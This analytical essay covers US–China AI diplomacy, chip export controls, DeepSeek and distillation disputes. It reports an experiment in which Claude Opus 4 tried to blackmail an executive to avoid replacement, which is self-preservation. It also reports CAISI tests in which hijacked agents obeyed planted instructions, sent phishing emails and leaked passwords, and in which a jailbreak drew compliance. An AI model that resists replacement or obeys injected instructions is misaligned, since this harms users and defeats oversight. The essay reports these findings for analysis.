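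Schmidt's message to Americans was more competitive. That December he published *How the U.S. Can Win the AI Race* (Schmidt, 2025), which urged the country to compete on all fronts. In May 2026 he told a Washington audience that he and others had worked very hard to keep AI chips out of China, and that the policy was starting to fail. *谷歌前CEO施密特批中国AI开源* (ITHome, 2026) reports that he disliked China's promotion of open-source AI because it was largely outside the control of the United States or anyone else.

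Schmidt has also made friendly remarks about China to Americans, so his audience does not fully explain what he says. In San Francisco in October 2026, he said that China was about six months behind the United States in AI, that the competition was not zero-sum and that China was not an enemy. The source for these remarks is China Daily's *谷歌前CEO：中美AI差距仅6个月 未来全球多数国家或用中国模型* (2026), and as a state newspaper it had reason to choose his friendliest lines.

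Most of these positions are compatible, since a government can compete for customers, restrict chips and still agree with its rival that no AI system may copy itself freely. His dislike of uncontrolled open models is also consistent with the 2025 strategy, which proposed an international ban on releasing the weights of models with an expert virologist's skills.

Schmidt's call for the United States to win fits less well with his own theory. Under that theory, China would sabotage an American project that came close to a decisive lead, so the United States can safely win only a smaller contest, such as the one for market share.

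His chip policy is even harder to reconcile with cooperation. *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes treating advanced chips like enriched uranium and urging China to guard its own, as the United States helped Russia to secure Soviet nuclear material through the Nunn–Lugar programme. But Russia already owned that material, whereas Washington is trying to stop China from getting the chips. The paper's own example of smuggling is a shipment diverted through Singapore to China, and Chinese officials have little reason to stop smugglers who supply Chinese companies. The Strategist's *AI, arms control and the new cold war* similarly doubted, in reply to Kissinger and Allison, that Washington could recruit China to prevent the spread of AI while aiming its own controls at China.

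The authors also had business and defence interests. Schmidt runs the rocket maker Relativity Space and has invested in drones for Ukraine, and Scale AI worked for the US military. The strategy recommends more American drone manufacturing, which could benefit Schmidt. Its opposition to a government crash programme is harder to explain by self-interest, since Scale AI might well have been a supplier to such a programme.

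### Craig Mundie's referee

Craig Mundie, a former head of research and strategy at Microsoft, wrote the book *Genesis* with Kissinger and Schmidt. The columnist Thomas Friedman made Mundie's proposal for a "trust adjudicator" widely known in 2025. Friedman's *The one danger that should unite the US and China* describes a system that the two countries would design together and install in every AI-enabled product. It would check each action against a country's laws and, where no law applied, against widely shared moral beliefs. The mailing-list post *Craig Mundie and Tom Friedman on global AI governance* quotes Mundie describing it as "a wrapper around an existing AI" that would permit or block each attempted output.

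Three working groups, modelled on US–Soviet arms talks, would handle the technology, the law and the diplomacy. Countries that wanted to trade in AI products with the United States and China would have to adopt the system. Mundie and some colleagues had tried to teach a model moral reasoning by training it on 200 fables from two countries. He told Friedman the experiment was small but promising, though the column gives no measurements.

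The plan makes most sense for trade. An American patient might accept a Chinese hip implant that contains AI if a trusted referee kept it within American law. The plan would do less to stop deliberate attacks. A criminal who downloaded an open-weight model could run it without the wrapper, and a government's law may permit its spies to attack foreign networks. The referee would also be an AI system that someone would have to align, and each country would worry that the other had hidden a backdoor in it. Of the six kinds of cooperation, the plan is closest to sharing alignment techniques.

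By May 2026, after Anthropic and OpenAI had disclosed models that were very good at finding and exploiting software flaws, Mundie was making a narrower case. In The New York Times' *The U.S. and China Have a Common Foe* (2026), also by Friedman, he argued that the two countries should control the spread of such systems and build defences, "if only on this narrow issue". He pointed out that the United States and China had deterred each other from attacking power grids because each could retaliate, a threat that would not deter a small criminal group with no grid of its own. This proposal is more realistic because, like the Lima statement, it requires each government to do only what it already wants to do.

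### How far the nuclear comparison holds

Kissinger and Allison themselves named three differences between AI and nuclear weapons. The first, which Sullivan also raised, is that inspectors can count missiles but not algorithms. Kissinger and Allison called the essence of AI "conceptual". Hendrycks and colleagues answer that computing power largely determines what a model can do, and that companies train frontier models on large numbers of specialised chips in data centres that satellites can see. Inspectors can count chips, but they cannot learn from the count what the chips are doing, and the count becomes less informative as researchers find ways to do more with fewer chips.

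The second difference is that governments built nuclear weapons, while private companies lead in AI and compete fiercely with one another. This complicates negotiation, because neither president can promise that companies will show restraint without first having the power to require it. Private ownership does not rule out inspection, since nuclear treaties have also restricted corporate activity.

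The third difference, the speed of AI development, is a bigger problem. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty was signed 23 years after Hiroshima, and START, the first treaty to cut long-range arsenals, was signed after 46. In October 2023, Kissinger and Allison wrote that some experts expected machines to start setting their own objectives within five years. Three years later, the US and China have agreed on declarations, a dialogue and an incident channel.

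AI's civilian uses further weaken the comparison. CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022) notes that AI, unlike missiles or landmines, has countless non-military uses, and says a complete ban on military AI is probably infeasible. Nuclear technology has civilian uses too, but reactor fuel generally needs further enrichment before it can go into a bomb, whereas the same AI model can repair one company's software and attack another's.

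The record on verification is more encouraging. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, found no known major failure in the strongest inspection system for each of three kinds of nuclear treaty. Weaker earlier systems did fail, including one that concentrated on the sites a country declared, under which Iraq came close to a bomb. Baker thinks checking AI chips could become about as manageable as nuclear inspection if engineers first develop ways to inspect them without exposing secrets. He also recommends starting with a limited system, as Washington and Moscow did when they accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before long-range ones.

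But those precedents involved Moscow. China has never accepted negotiated limits on its nuclear arsenal, so the United States would be asking it for a kind of agreement the two countries have never had. The US–Russian treaties have also weakened. *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, from the Finnish Institute of International Affairs, notes that the United States left the treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 2019 and that Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023.

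### A draft treaty

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has long warned of human extinction from AI, has drafted a full agreement that addresses most of these problems. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The coalition would ban training runs that use more than 10^24 calculations, and would have to approve and monitor those above 10^22. Training DeepSeek's R1 model of January 2025 took about four times the upper limit.

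The coalition would find existing chips, track new ones and station inspectors where companies use them. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. These limits on chips address the objection that AI is too abstract to count. People could keep using existing models, and the treaty would exempt safe, specialised systems such as self-driving cars, which partly addresses the objection about civilian use.

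Limits on chips alone would not work for long. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, in a little over four years a developer could use an unmonitored training run of 10^22 operations to match a model that takes 10^24 today. The draft therefore also restricts research, and inspectors would interview the thousands or tens of thousands of people able to do it. Arms control treaties have rarely needed to restrict ideas so closely, and interviews would miss research done by AI systems.

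Scher and colleagues admit that the treaty would give up the US lead, forgo useful technology, risk leaks through inspections and create opportunities for authoritarian abuse. They also say that the political will does not yet exist, so they propose starting with transparency measures and building from there. Whether the treaty is worth these drawbacks depends mostly on how great the danger from AI is. Someone who shares their view that superintelligence built with current methods would probably kill everyone should accept the treaty, but someone who mainly fears accidents and terrorism could get much of the benefit from narrower agreements.

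A country could also withdraw from an AI agreement. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) calls START perhaps the closest precedent for limits on AI. That treaty let either side withdraw on six months' notice if extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests. Six months changed little when nuclear arsenals were already in the thousands, but it is roughly the whole American lead in AI by Schmidt's estimate. Scher and colleagues concede that a country that kept its chips might be able to restart development quickly, leaving others little time to stop it.

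## Company statements after DeepSeek's January 2025 release

On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasoned through hard problems about as well as OpenAI's o1, which OpenAI had previewed only four months earlier. R1 was open-weight, so anyone could download and run it. DeepSeek had built it on V3, a general model released in December 2024, and said V3 cost $5.58 million to train.

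Commentators compared that sum with the billions that American companies were spending. Bank of America called the figure misleading because it left out research, experiments and data, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*. DeepSeek had said in its paper on V3 that the figure covered only the final training run. Investors were alarmed anyway, and the chip maker Nvidia lost about 17 percent of its value in a day. Many Americans had expected China to stay well behind because the best models were very expensive to train and export controls kept the best chips from Chinese companies, but R1 cast doubt on both reasons.

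### OpenAI: from compliments to "state-controlled"

Altman's first comments were relaxed. He posted on X on 27 January that R1 was impressive, particularly for its price, and that it was invigorating to have a new competitor. Four days later, in a Reddit Q&A, he said that OpenAI would have a smaller lead than in earlier years and that he thought the company had been on the wrong side of history about open-source models.

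OpenAI also suspected DeepSeek of distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one to copy some of its abilities. OpenAI's terms forbid customers to build competing models this way. The company began raising the matter privately soon after R1 came out, according to the Taipei Times (2026). Just Security reports that Microsoft's researchers had seen people allegedly affiliated with DeepSeek extract large volumes of data through OpenAI's programming interface in 2024. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, said there was "substantial evidence" when R1 appeared, but neither he nor OpenAI published enough for outsiders to check the accusation.

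By March, OpenAI's tone was much harsher. Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs, sent the company's proposals for the planned US AI strategy to the White House on 13 March. Lehane (2025) conceded that R1's reasoning was "at best on par with several US models", but wrote that DeepSeek showed the American lead was "not wide and is narrowing". He called DeepSeek "simultaneously state-subsidized, state-controlled, and freely available" and compared it to Huawei.

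To support this, Lehane argued that Chinese law requires DeepSeek to hand over user data and that the Communist Party could compel it to manipulate its models. These are reasons to think the state could control DeepSeek, which is a weaker claim than "state-controlled". DeepSeek grew out of a private hedge fund. The data concern applies mainly to people who use DeepSeek's own app or servers, since those who run the downloaded model on their own computers need not send DeepSeek anything. Hidden manipulation would be a danger in either case.

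Lehane requested narrower restrictions than his language suggests. He wanted to sort countries into three tiers and bar the third, China and its close partners, from American AI. Security rules for data centres in first-tier countries "could include" a ban on Chinese-made equipment and on models that violate privacy and create security risks. He did not propose to stop Americans from downloading R1, although members of Congress had already introduced bills to keep DeepSeek off government devices.

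Lehane also cited competition with China when he asked for relief from state AI laws and for the freedom to train on copyrighted material. Both would have benefited OpenAI even without DeepSeek. The copyright request is in tension with the complaint about distillation, because OpenAI wanted to learn from other people's work without their permission but objected when a rival learned from OpenAI's work. The legal questions differ, since one concerns copyright and the other a contract with customers.

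### Anthropic: an expected advance and a case for chip controls

In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, published on 29 January, Dario Amodei credited DeepSeek with real engineering innovations in V3 but said its low cost fit an existing trend. He guessed that the cost of training a model of a given quality was falling about fourfold a year. V3 was also worse than the leading American models, and he thought that gap accounted for another factor of two in cost. Together, the two factors would make a model like V3 about eight times cheaper to train than American models from a year earlier.

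Anthropic had spent "a few $10M's" on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If that means $30 million to $50 million, DeepSeek's figure was about five to nine times lower, roughly in line with the trend. Amodei concluded that V3 came close to American models seven to ten months older. He was judging a competitor, and outsiders can't check Sonnet's cost or the internal tests on which he said Sonnet stayed ahead, though his argument depends only on rough figures.

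He found R1 less interesting than V3. Developers had only just begun to teach reasoning through large-scale reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for solving problems. Small amounts of spending still produced large gains, so several companies could briefly produce similar models. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also thought the excitement about DeepSeek was exaggerated.

Amodei focused mainly on chips. DeepSeek reportedly had about 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper generation, worth around $1 billion. He guessed that this was within a factor of two or three of what the major American companies had. Some of DeepSeek's chips were H100s, which the US had never allowed Nvidia to sell to China. Others were H800s, which were legal to sell there until October 2023, and H20s, which were still legal but which he wanted banned. He argued that smugglers could hide tens of thousands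 of chips but not the millions that developers would need for AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything, which he expected in 2026 or 2027. He concluded that R1 made export controls "even more existentially important than they were a week ago".

Amodei acknowledged that the count of 50,000 chips was unconfirmed. If it was right, DeepSeek had not been much shorter of chips than its American rivals, so its success is weak evidence of how well the export controls would work against a company with far fewer. In that case R1 did not prove the controls useless, but it did not show that they would succeed either.

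Amodei called DeepSeek's staff "smart, curious researchers" who were "beholden to an authoritarian government", and did not treat them as enemies. His description is closer to the evidence than Lehane's. A week later he told the newsletter ChinaTalk that he would be "happy to have DeepSeek copy" Anthropic's methods for supervising and steering AI systems. This amounts to sharing alignment techniques through publication, which requires no agreement with China.

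### Tests of DeepSeek's models

In the same interview, Amodei said Anthropic tests whether models will produce information about biological weapons that people cannot find on Google or easily find in textbooks. He said DeepSeek's model did "the worst of basically any model we'd ever tested", with "absolutely no blocks whatsoever". He gave no scores or number of questions and did not say which DeepSeek model he meant, though R1 was the one under discussion.

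Amodei's test measured whether R1 would answer the questions, and he said he did not think current models were "literally dangerous in this way". Blocks on answers also protect less in an open-weight model, because a skilled user can remove them with further training. The test is better evidence that DeepSeek had neglected a precaution than that R1 had enabled users to make a weapon. Amodei advised DeepSeek to take such risks seriously because models might become dangerous later that year or the next.

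In September 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), published a comparison of three DeepSeek models with three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic on 19 benchmarks. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* describes two security tests.

In one test of hijacking, the evaluators gave AI agents ordinary tasks in a simulated environment and planted malicious instructions for them to find. Agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model, R1-0528 (an updated version of R1), were on average 12 times more likely to obey those instructions than agents running on the American frontier models. Some sent phishing emails or passed on users' passwords. NIST's announcement gives the ratio but not how often either group obeyed.

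The other test used a common jailbreak, a way of wording a request to get round a model's safeguards. R1-0528 complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. This is the strongest published evidence that DeepSeek's safeguards were much weaker than those of the American models. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, concluded more broadly that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted", though his department had tested only one foreign company.

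Weak safeguards are a reason to help Chinese developers improve them, as well as a reason to avoid Chinese products, though making an agent more resistant to hijacking also makes it easier to sell. CAISI did not need China's help to test DeepSeek's models because anyone can download them.

CAISI also found that the best American model solved over 20 percent more software and hacking tasks than DeepSeek's best, and that one American model cost 35 percent less to use at a similar level of performance. But NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, from May 2026, found that DeepSeek's new model was cheaper than the closest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks. The model's abilities were about eight months behind the frontier, although the benchmarks DeepSeek chose suggested a gap of about two months.

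Eight months is within the range Amodei estimated for V3 more than a year earlier. The two estimates use different methods, but they give little evidence that the lead kept shrinking after R1. At the end of 2026, the leading Chinese models are still some months behind the best American ones overall, though Anthropic warned in September that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 rivalled its own Claude Mythos at hacking (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

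### The distillation accusations of 2026

OpenAI complained about DeepSeek again on 12 February 2026, in a memo to the US House committee on competition with China. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Claims China's DeepSeek Distilled US Models to Gain an Edge* quotes OpenAI's accusation that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American work. OpenAI said it had detected new methods of evading its defences.

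Anthropic had taken no position on distillation in January 2025, but it made its own accusation 11 days after OpenAI's memo. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to the Chinese company MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. It said it had traced the exchanges through network addresses and other technical records, in some cases to individual researchers.

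DeepSeek's share was less than 1 percent of the total. But some of its prompts asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer, and a fairly small set of such examples can help a lot in the later stages of training. Others asked for inoffensive replies to questions about dissidents and party leaders, probably to teach DeepSeek's own models to avoid those subjects.

Anthropic called distillation a legitimate method that developers routinely use to make cheaper versions of their own models. It objected to the fraud and the loss of safeguards. A company that copies Claude's coding ability collects answers to coding questions, so its model may learn to code without training on examples of Claude refusing requests about weapons. This mechanism is plausible, but Anthropic said only that copied models were "unlikely" to keep the safeguards and published no measurements.

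In April Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, also accused mostly China-based actors of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns", according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). In June Anthropic told senators that Alibaba's Qwen laboratory had used 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges since April, according to Constantin's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (2026).

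Moonshot released Kimi K3, a very strong open-weight model, on 16 July. Within a week Kratsios said the US government had information that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Claude Fable to build it (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Researchers objected to the lack of evidence (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called K3 "pretty good" and thought it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had used OpenAI's outputs (The Next Web, *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation*). China's commerce ministry denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models and said distillation was common in both countries, according to a translation in CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*.

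In September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of extracting billions of tokens since 2024. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reports that the agencies thought the Chinese government was probably aware of it. On 30 September OpenAI accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation, which it had declined to do in July. The agencies' support makes the general charge more credible than it was in January 2025, but it doesn't show how much any particular model depended on copying. Trump and Xi still agreed to an AI dialogue that month.

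### A new argument for old positions

Both companies had called for a firm American lead before R1 appeared.

| Company and subject | Before R1 | After R1 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI on the US lead | "Far from guaranteed" (Altman, July 2024) | "Not wide and is narrowing" (Lehane, March 2025) |
| OpenAI on China's aims | China aims to lead the world in AI by 2030 (Altman, July 2024) | The Communist Party is "determined to overtake us by 2030" (Lehane, March 2025) |
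| OpenAI on engagement | A US-led coalition that keeps up a dialogue with China (Altman, July 2024) | A tier system that bars China from American AI (Lehane, March 2025) |
| Anthropic on chips | Stronger controls needed (Amodei and Matt Pottinger, early January 2025) | Controls "even more existentially important" (Amodei, 29 January 2025) |
| Anthropic on Chinese chip making | Huawei's chips "substantially less capable" than Nvidia's (Amodei and Pottinger) | Chinese chips will not compete "any time soon" (Amodei, 29 January 2025) |

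Lehane wrote that his copyright proposal updated OpenAI's Economic Blueprint and that his other proposals derived from it. OpenAI had first published the Blueprint a week before R1. Amodei told ChinaTalk that his belief in keeping the United States ahead was "not anything new". DeepSeek therefore gave both companies a vivid example to support positions they already held. Some details did change, as OpenAI could now name a Chinese company and propose restricting Chinese models. In August 2025 it also released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language model in more than five years, which fits the second thoughts Altman had expressed on Reddit.

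Anthropic changed its explanation of Chinese AI progress but argued from both explanations that chip export controls should stay. In January 2025, Amodei attributed DeepSeek's success to talented engineers with plenty of chips. In February 2026, Anthropic said that the rapid advances of the companies it accused of distillation depended "in significant part" on abilities taken from American models, and that large-scale distillation itself required advanced chips.

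The conclusion may still be right, because a chip shortage would hamper a company whether it innovates or copies. But if almost any Chinese success can be counted as support for the controls, these successes are weak tests of them. A better test would be a Chinese model that matched the best American ones without using smuggled chips or the outputs of American models. Kratsios accused Moonshot of using both for K3, so it matters whether he can prove it.

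## Anthropic's case for chip controls together with safety talks

Amodei's January 2025 essay on DeepSeek argued for keeping advanced chips from China. In other essays, an interview and a company paper, he and Anthropic have said that the United States should also talk to China about safety, at least in some circumstances. They see no conflict between controls and talks, arguing that a shortage of chips would hold China back and that the resulting American lead would let the United States be more cautious at home and negotiate better terms abroad. But Anthropic has often argued for controls without mentioning talks.

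### What Anthropic said, and to whom

In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, which is mostly about the benefits of AI, Dario Amodei proposed an "entente strategy". A coalition of democracies would secure its chip supply, build powerful AI quickly and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and chip-making equipment. It would use AI to gain military superiority (the stick) and offer the benefits of AI to countries that supported it (the carrot). Amodei hoped the coalition's worst adversaries would eventually accept the same bargain and "give up competing with democracies in order to receive all the benefits". He did not propose safety talks with them.

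Amodei said much more about China in a February 2025 interview with Jordan Schneider for ChinaTalk. He was "relatively skeptical" of cooperation but added, "I think we should try." He had heard that American officials who raised AI safety with China met little interest, and he thought contact between researchers was the most likely route to cooperation. He said a treaty or shared goals might make things "10% safer", which he considered well worth having. He also wanted to sell China access to powerful models for work such as drug development, while blocking requests about weapons.

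In *Testimony of Jack Clark*, Clark (2025), a co-founder of Anthropic, told the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) that the United States could win the AI race but also had "to get safety right". He asked for stronger chip controls, more government testing of models and faster adoption of AI by federal agencies. His written testimony does not mention talks with China, although one passage seems to give a reason for them. In an experiment, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4 had tried to blackmail a fictional executive to avoid being replaced. Clark said that Americans could manage this kind of risk at home "but can't manage it in China".

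In September 2025 Anthropic, which already barred people in China from using Claude, extended the ban to companies anywhere in the world that were majority-owned by Chinese entities. Chhabra (2025), in *Statement for the Record*, explained the change to a Senate subcommittee that December. Chinese companies had been using foreign subsidiaries to get access to American AI, and Chinese law could still compel them to share data and work with the military. Anthropic also did not want Claude to help Chinese AI products win customers abroad.

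Tarun Chhabra led the American delegation at the 2024 Geneva talks before he became Anthropic's head of national security. This made him unusually well placed to tell senators what official dialogue with China could achieve, but his statement does not mention it, possibly because the hearing was about countering China.

In January 2026, Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that the United States should "absolutely not be selling chips, chip-making tools, or datacenters to the CCP". He compared such sales to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea, as he had at the World Economic Forum in Davos that month. He called himself "generally a skeptic about most kinds of international cooperation on AI", but saw biological weapons as one likely exception because "even dictatorships do not want massive bioterrorist attacks". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *On The Adolescence of Technology*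 that the essay was entirely consistent with Amodei's earlier statements. That seems right about China, since Amodei had also been sceptical in the ChinaTalk interview.

Anthropic most clearly paired chip controls with safety talks in *2028*, published in May 2026. The paper describes one future in which democracies have a commanding lead in AI and another in which China is nearly level. In a short passage, the company said it supported "international AI safety dialogue with AI experts in China, when possible", and that it thought the prospects for this were best "when the US maintains a large capabilities advantage". A month later, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* described the coalition of democracies in more detail but did not discuss talks with China.

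| Date and source | Audience | On talking to or sharing with China | Kind of cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024, Amodei | General readers | No safety talks; benefits of AI for adversaries that "give up competing" | None |
| February 2025, Schneider | People who follow Chinese technology | "I think we should try" | Dialogue, mainly between researchers; alignment techniques through publication |
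| June 2025, Clark | House committee on the CCP | Nothing in the written testimony | None |
| December 2025, Chhabra | Senate subcommittee | Nothing on dialogue; defends the ban on Chinese-owned customers | None |
| January 2026, Amodei | General readers | Sceptical, except perhaps on biological weapons | A narrow agreement on biological weapons |
| May 2026, Anthropic | US policymakers | Supports dialogue "when possible" | Dialogue between experts |
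| June 2026, Amodei | US policymakers and public | Nothing on talks; "ideally, the entire world" joins the coalition | Common standards, for members |

### Why level rivals would not slow down

The case for pairing controls with talks starts from Amodei's claim to Schneider that if the United States and China were "neck and neck at every stage", both would rationally keep going because AI has so much economic and military value. He called a common argument against AI regulation, that China will jump ahead if America slows itself down, "absolutely correct". American companies can escape this kind of race with each other because one law can bind them all, but no such law binds the two governments.

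This holds only while each government prefers to race regardless of what the other does. Amodei said a "truly convincing demonstration" that AI was an imminent danger to civilisation might change that. He did not think anyone had produced one, and told people who wanted a pause that finding such evidence should be their top priority.

By June 2026, Amodei thought the evidence of AI's risks had become "undeniable", mainly because of Claude Mythos Preview's skill at finding security flaws. He expected biological risks to follow, and then loss of control. This evidence still fell short of the demonstration he had asked for. He used it to argue for binding regulation in the United States, but did not ask whether it had also improved the chances of an agreement with China. AI executives returned to slowing down AI development in essays that September and November.

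Amodei's other reason for doubting an agreement was that nobody could enforce it. This is in some tension with his claim that chips are "the single greatest bottleneck to powerful AI". The more AI depends on chips, the easier it would be to verify a limit by counting and monitoring them, provided that China let inspectors in.

### What a lead would be spent on

Amodei told Schneider that if the United States were two years ahead, it might spend six months of that lead making its models safe and still be 18 months ahead. He admitted that the plan might be futile. In January 2026 he again described a buffer that democracies could "spend" on building AI more carefully.

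The actual lead has been much shorter. Clark put DeepSeek's R1 and its May 2025 update about six months behind the American frontier on some of Anthropic's security tests. In May 2026, Anthropic estimated the lead at "at least several months", and the US government's testers put DeepSeek's newest model about eight months behind. If the United States used six months of an eight-month lead, it would have two left. The example therefore describes what might be possible with better controls, which Anthropic thinks could produce a lead of 12 to 24 months.

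Even a long lead over China would not make American companies slow down, because their closest competitors are one another. Without regulation that binds them all, they could use up the lead by racing each other. Amodei favors such regulation, but in January 2026 he complained that American policymakers had largely rejected both export controls and "judicious regulation". Anthropic's June proposal would require independent testing of the most powerful models and let the government block dangerous ones.

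Anthropic has also described a different use for the lead. In its favourable scenario for 2028, democracies use the "breathing room" to set rules and norms while the American lead is still growing, and the company does not propose slowing development in that scenario. A country can slow its own laboratories out of caution and still extend its lead only if chip controls slow its rival more.

### How much of the lead comes from chips

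The United States has far more computing power than China. Anthropic cites an analysis that found Huawei would produce 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. Another study estimated that stricter controls would leave the United States with about 11 times as much computing power as China's whole AI sector. According to Chhabra, the best American-designed chips were about four times as capable as the best Chinese ones in late 2025.

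Chinese models are only months behind, which is surprising given such a large gap in chips. Anthropic says the lag is small because Chinese laboratories have excellent researchers, smuggle chips, rent restricted chips in foreign data centres and distil American models. The controls did not cover renting, because US law restricted the sale of chips but not their remote use.

A rough calculation supports this explanation. Amodei estimated in his DeepSeek essay that the cost of training a model of a given quality falls about fourfold a year. If a Chinese company can match an American model as soon as efficiency gains make up for its shortage of computing power, a company with one-eleventh of the computing power would need about 21 months, which is within the 12 to 24 months that Anthropic hopes for. A delay of six to eight months would mean the American company had only about two to two and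 a half times as much computing power, which is close to Amodei's guess about DeepSeek's chips in early 2025.

The calculation assumes that Chinese companies become more efficient as fast as American ones and use a similar share of their chips for training. If those assumptions are roughly right, chips matter as much as Anthropic says, but Chinese companies have had access to far more computing power than Huawei's output alone would provide.

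Anthropic also points to Chinese executives who say the controls are holding them back. One said that a supply of restricted American chips would make a "huge, really huge" difference. Anthropic discounts Chinese officials and state media who call the controls futile, because they probably want to influence American policy. The same caution should apply to executives who want to buy the chips, although their complaints are consistent with the production figures.

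Amodei does not expect the advantage to last. He wrote in a footnote that controls could slow China for no more than "a few years", because it would eventually make its own chips. He had told ChinaTalk that this would probably take 10 to 15 years, while the critical period for AI would come by 2030 at the latest. The controls would therefore do less for safety if powerful AI arrived as late as 2038. He would still refuse to sell the chips in that case, because he thinks China will build its own industry whether or not it can buy American chips.

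### Bargaining from strength

Amodei thought the United States could stay ahead for two years at most, so he told Schneider that the world would eventually need "some kind of international governance". He wanted the United States to lead in setting it up and to negotiate "from a place of strength". "The plan isn't just like, crush our adversaries," he said, adding that he did not think this would work anyway. Anthropic likewise expects a large lead to give the United States leverage over China on AI governance and trade.

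Neither gives an example of a leader that won a safety agreement from a weaker rival. In the history of nuclear weapons, a lead sometimes came before an agreement, but it was neither necessary nor enough. The Soviet Union refused the American plan of 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, but accepted the atmospheric test ban of 1963, when the United States had several times as many warheads. The two countries agreed to limit missile defences in 1972, when their arsenals were roughly comparable.

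A country that is behind also has a good reason to refuse limits, since they might keep it behind. It needs something in return, and Amodei proposes a share of the benefits of AI. But Anthropic's rules bar sales to the customers who might have used Claude for drug development in China, and Chhabra asked Congress and the administration to consider similar restrictions for the whole industry. Withholding access now might make it more valuable in a later deal, but Anthropic has not said what China would have to do to gain access.

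Time is another difficulty. According to Sullivan, the Lima statement on nuclear weapons took more than a year to negotiate. If the American lead can last only two years, officials would have to start serious talks well before securing it. Anthropic supports dialogue between experts, which could start early, but the company expects the best results later.

### Who could join the coalition

By June 2026, Amodei's proposed coalition had grown to cover more than chips and military power. Members would share chips and chip-making equipment freely among themselves and deny them to adversaries. They would also coordinate safety rules, defend one another against hostile uses of AI, share AI's economic benefits and help one another deal with job losses. Each country would keep full authority over its own affairs.

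Amodei would start the coalition with like-minded democracies and then admit countries "less naturally aligned but prepared to meet the coalition's standards". He wanted the benefits of membership and the disadvantages of exclusion to grow steadily. "Ideally, the entire world would eventually join," he wrote. He did not say who would judge applications or how a country might lose membership.

China could probably meet the safety standards if its government wanted to. It could require companies to have their models independently tested for dangerous abilities, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. The political standards would be far harder to meet, because the CCP would have to give up methods it uses to stay in power. Members would have to reject AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards like those Amodei proposes for the United States, including court or legislative oversight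 of autonomous weapons and limits on the bulk analysis of personal data. Anthropic says China's security agencies already use facial recognition and biometric data to control people in Xinjiang.

Amodei's proposal does not formally exclude China, but China could hardly qualify under its present system of government. The United States would not fully meet his standards either. He proposed several of the safeguards because American law lacked them, and noted that the government could still buy Americans' personal data for mass analysis. Altman's July 2026 proposal, as reported, had less demanding requirements and no political test.

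The coalition also offers no partial membership, so a country that accepted its safety rules but not its political ones would get no chips and have no say over the rules. A separate safety agreement could give China a reason to adopt common tests without giving it chips or asking it to change its government. Amodei's exception for biological weapons is a step toward such an agreement, but he did not make it part of the coalition.

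Pax Silica, a US-led group on the AI supply chain, has already had trouble deciding whom to admit. CEPA, a think tank, criticised it for having no clear definition of who qualified. Canada and the European Union were missing. The United States was also asking partners to coordinate their export controls while letting Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China for a 25 percent fee. Chhabra had urged senators to oppose those sales. Other countries have less reason to give up Chinese customers if the United States does not.

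### Objections and replies

Max Tegmark, the MIT physicist, attacked the plan in *The Hopium Wars*, soon after Amodei's 2024 essay appeared. He argued that an American attempt to get ahead "virtually guarantees" that China will race too, and that both countries will then neglect safety. He called this a "suicide race" because he expected developers to build human-level AI before anyone knew how to control it, in which case both countries would lose, whichever finished first.

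Tegmark wanted each country to adopt safety standards in its own interest, as countries do for drugs and aircraft. Developers could sell AI tools that met the standards but could not build human-level AI until they showed they could control it. The United States and China could later harmonise their rules and press other countries to adopt them.

Amodei in effect replies that the two countries will race "by default", so American restraint would only help China. Anthropic points out that Beijing launched its main programmes for chip independence years before the export controls. This shows that China wanted its own chips anyway, but it is little evidence of how hard China would have raced towards the most powerful AI. Tegmark's plan has a similar gap, because both governments would have to believe that human-level AI was too dangerous to build, and Amodei thought the evidence was not yet strong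 enough to persuade them.

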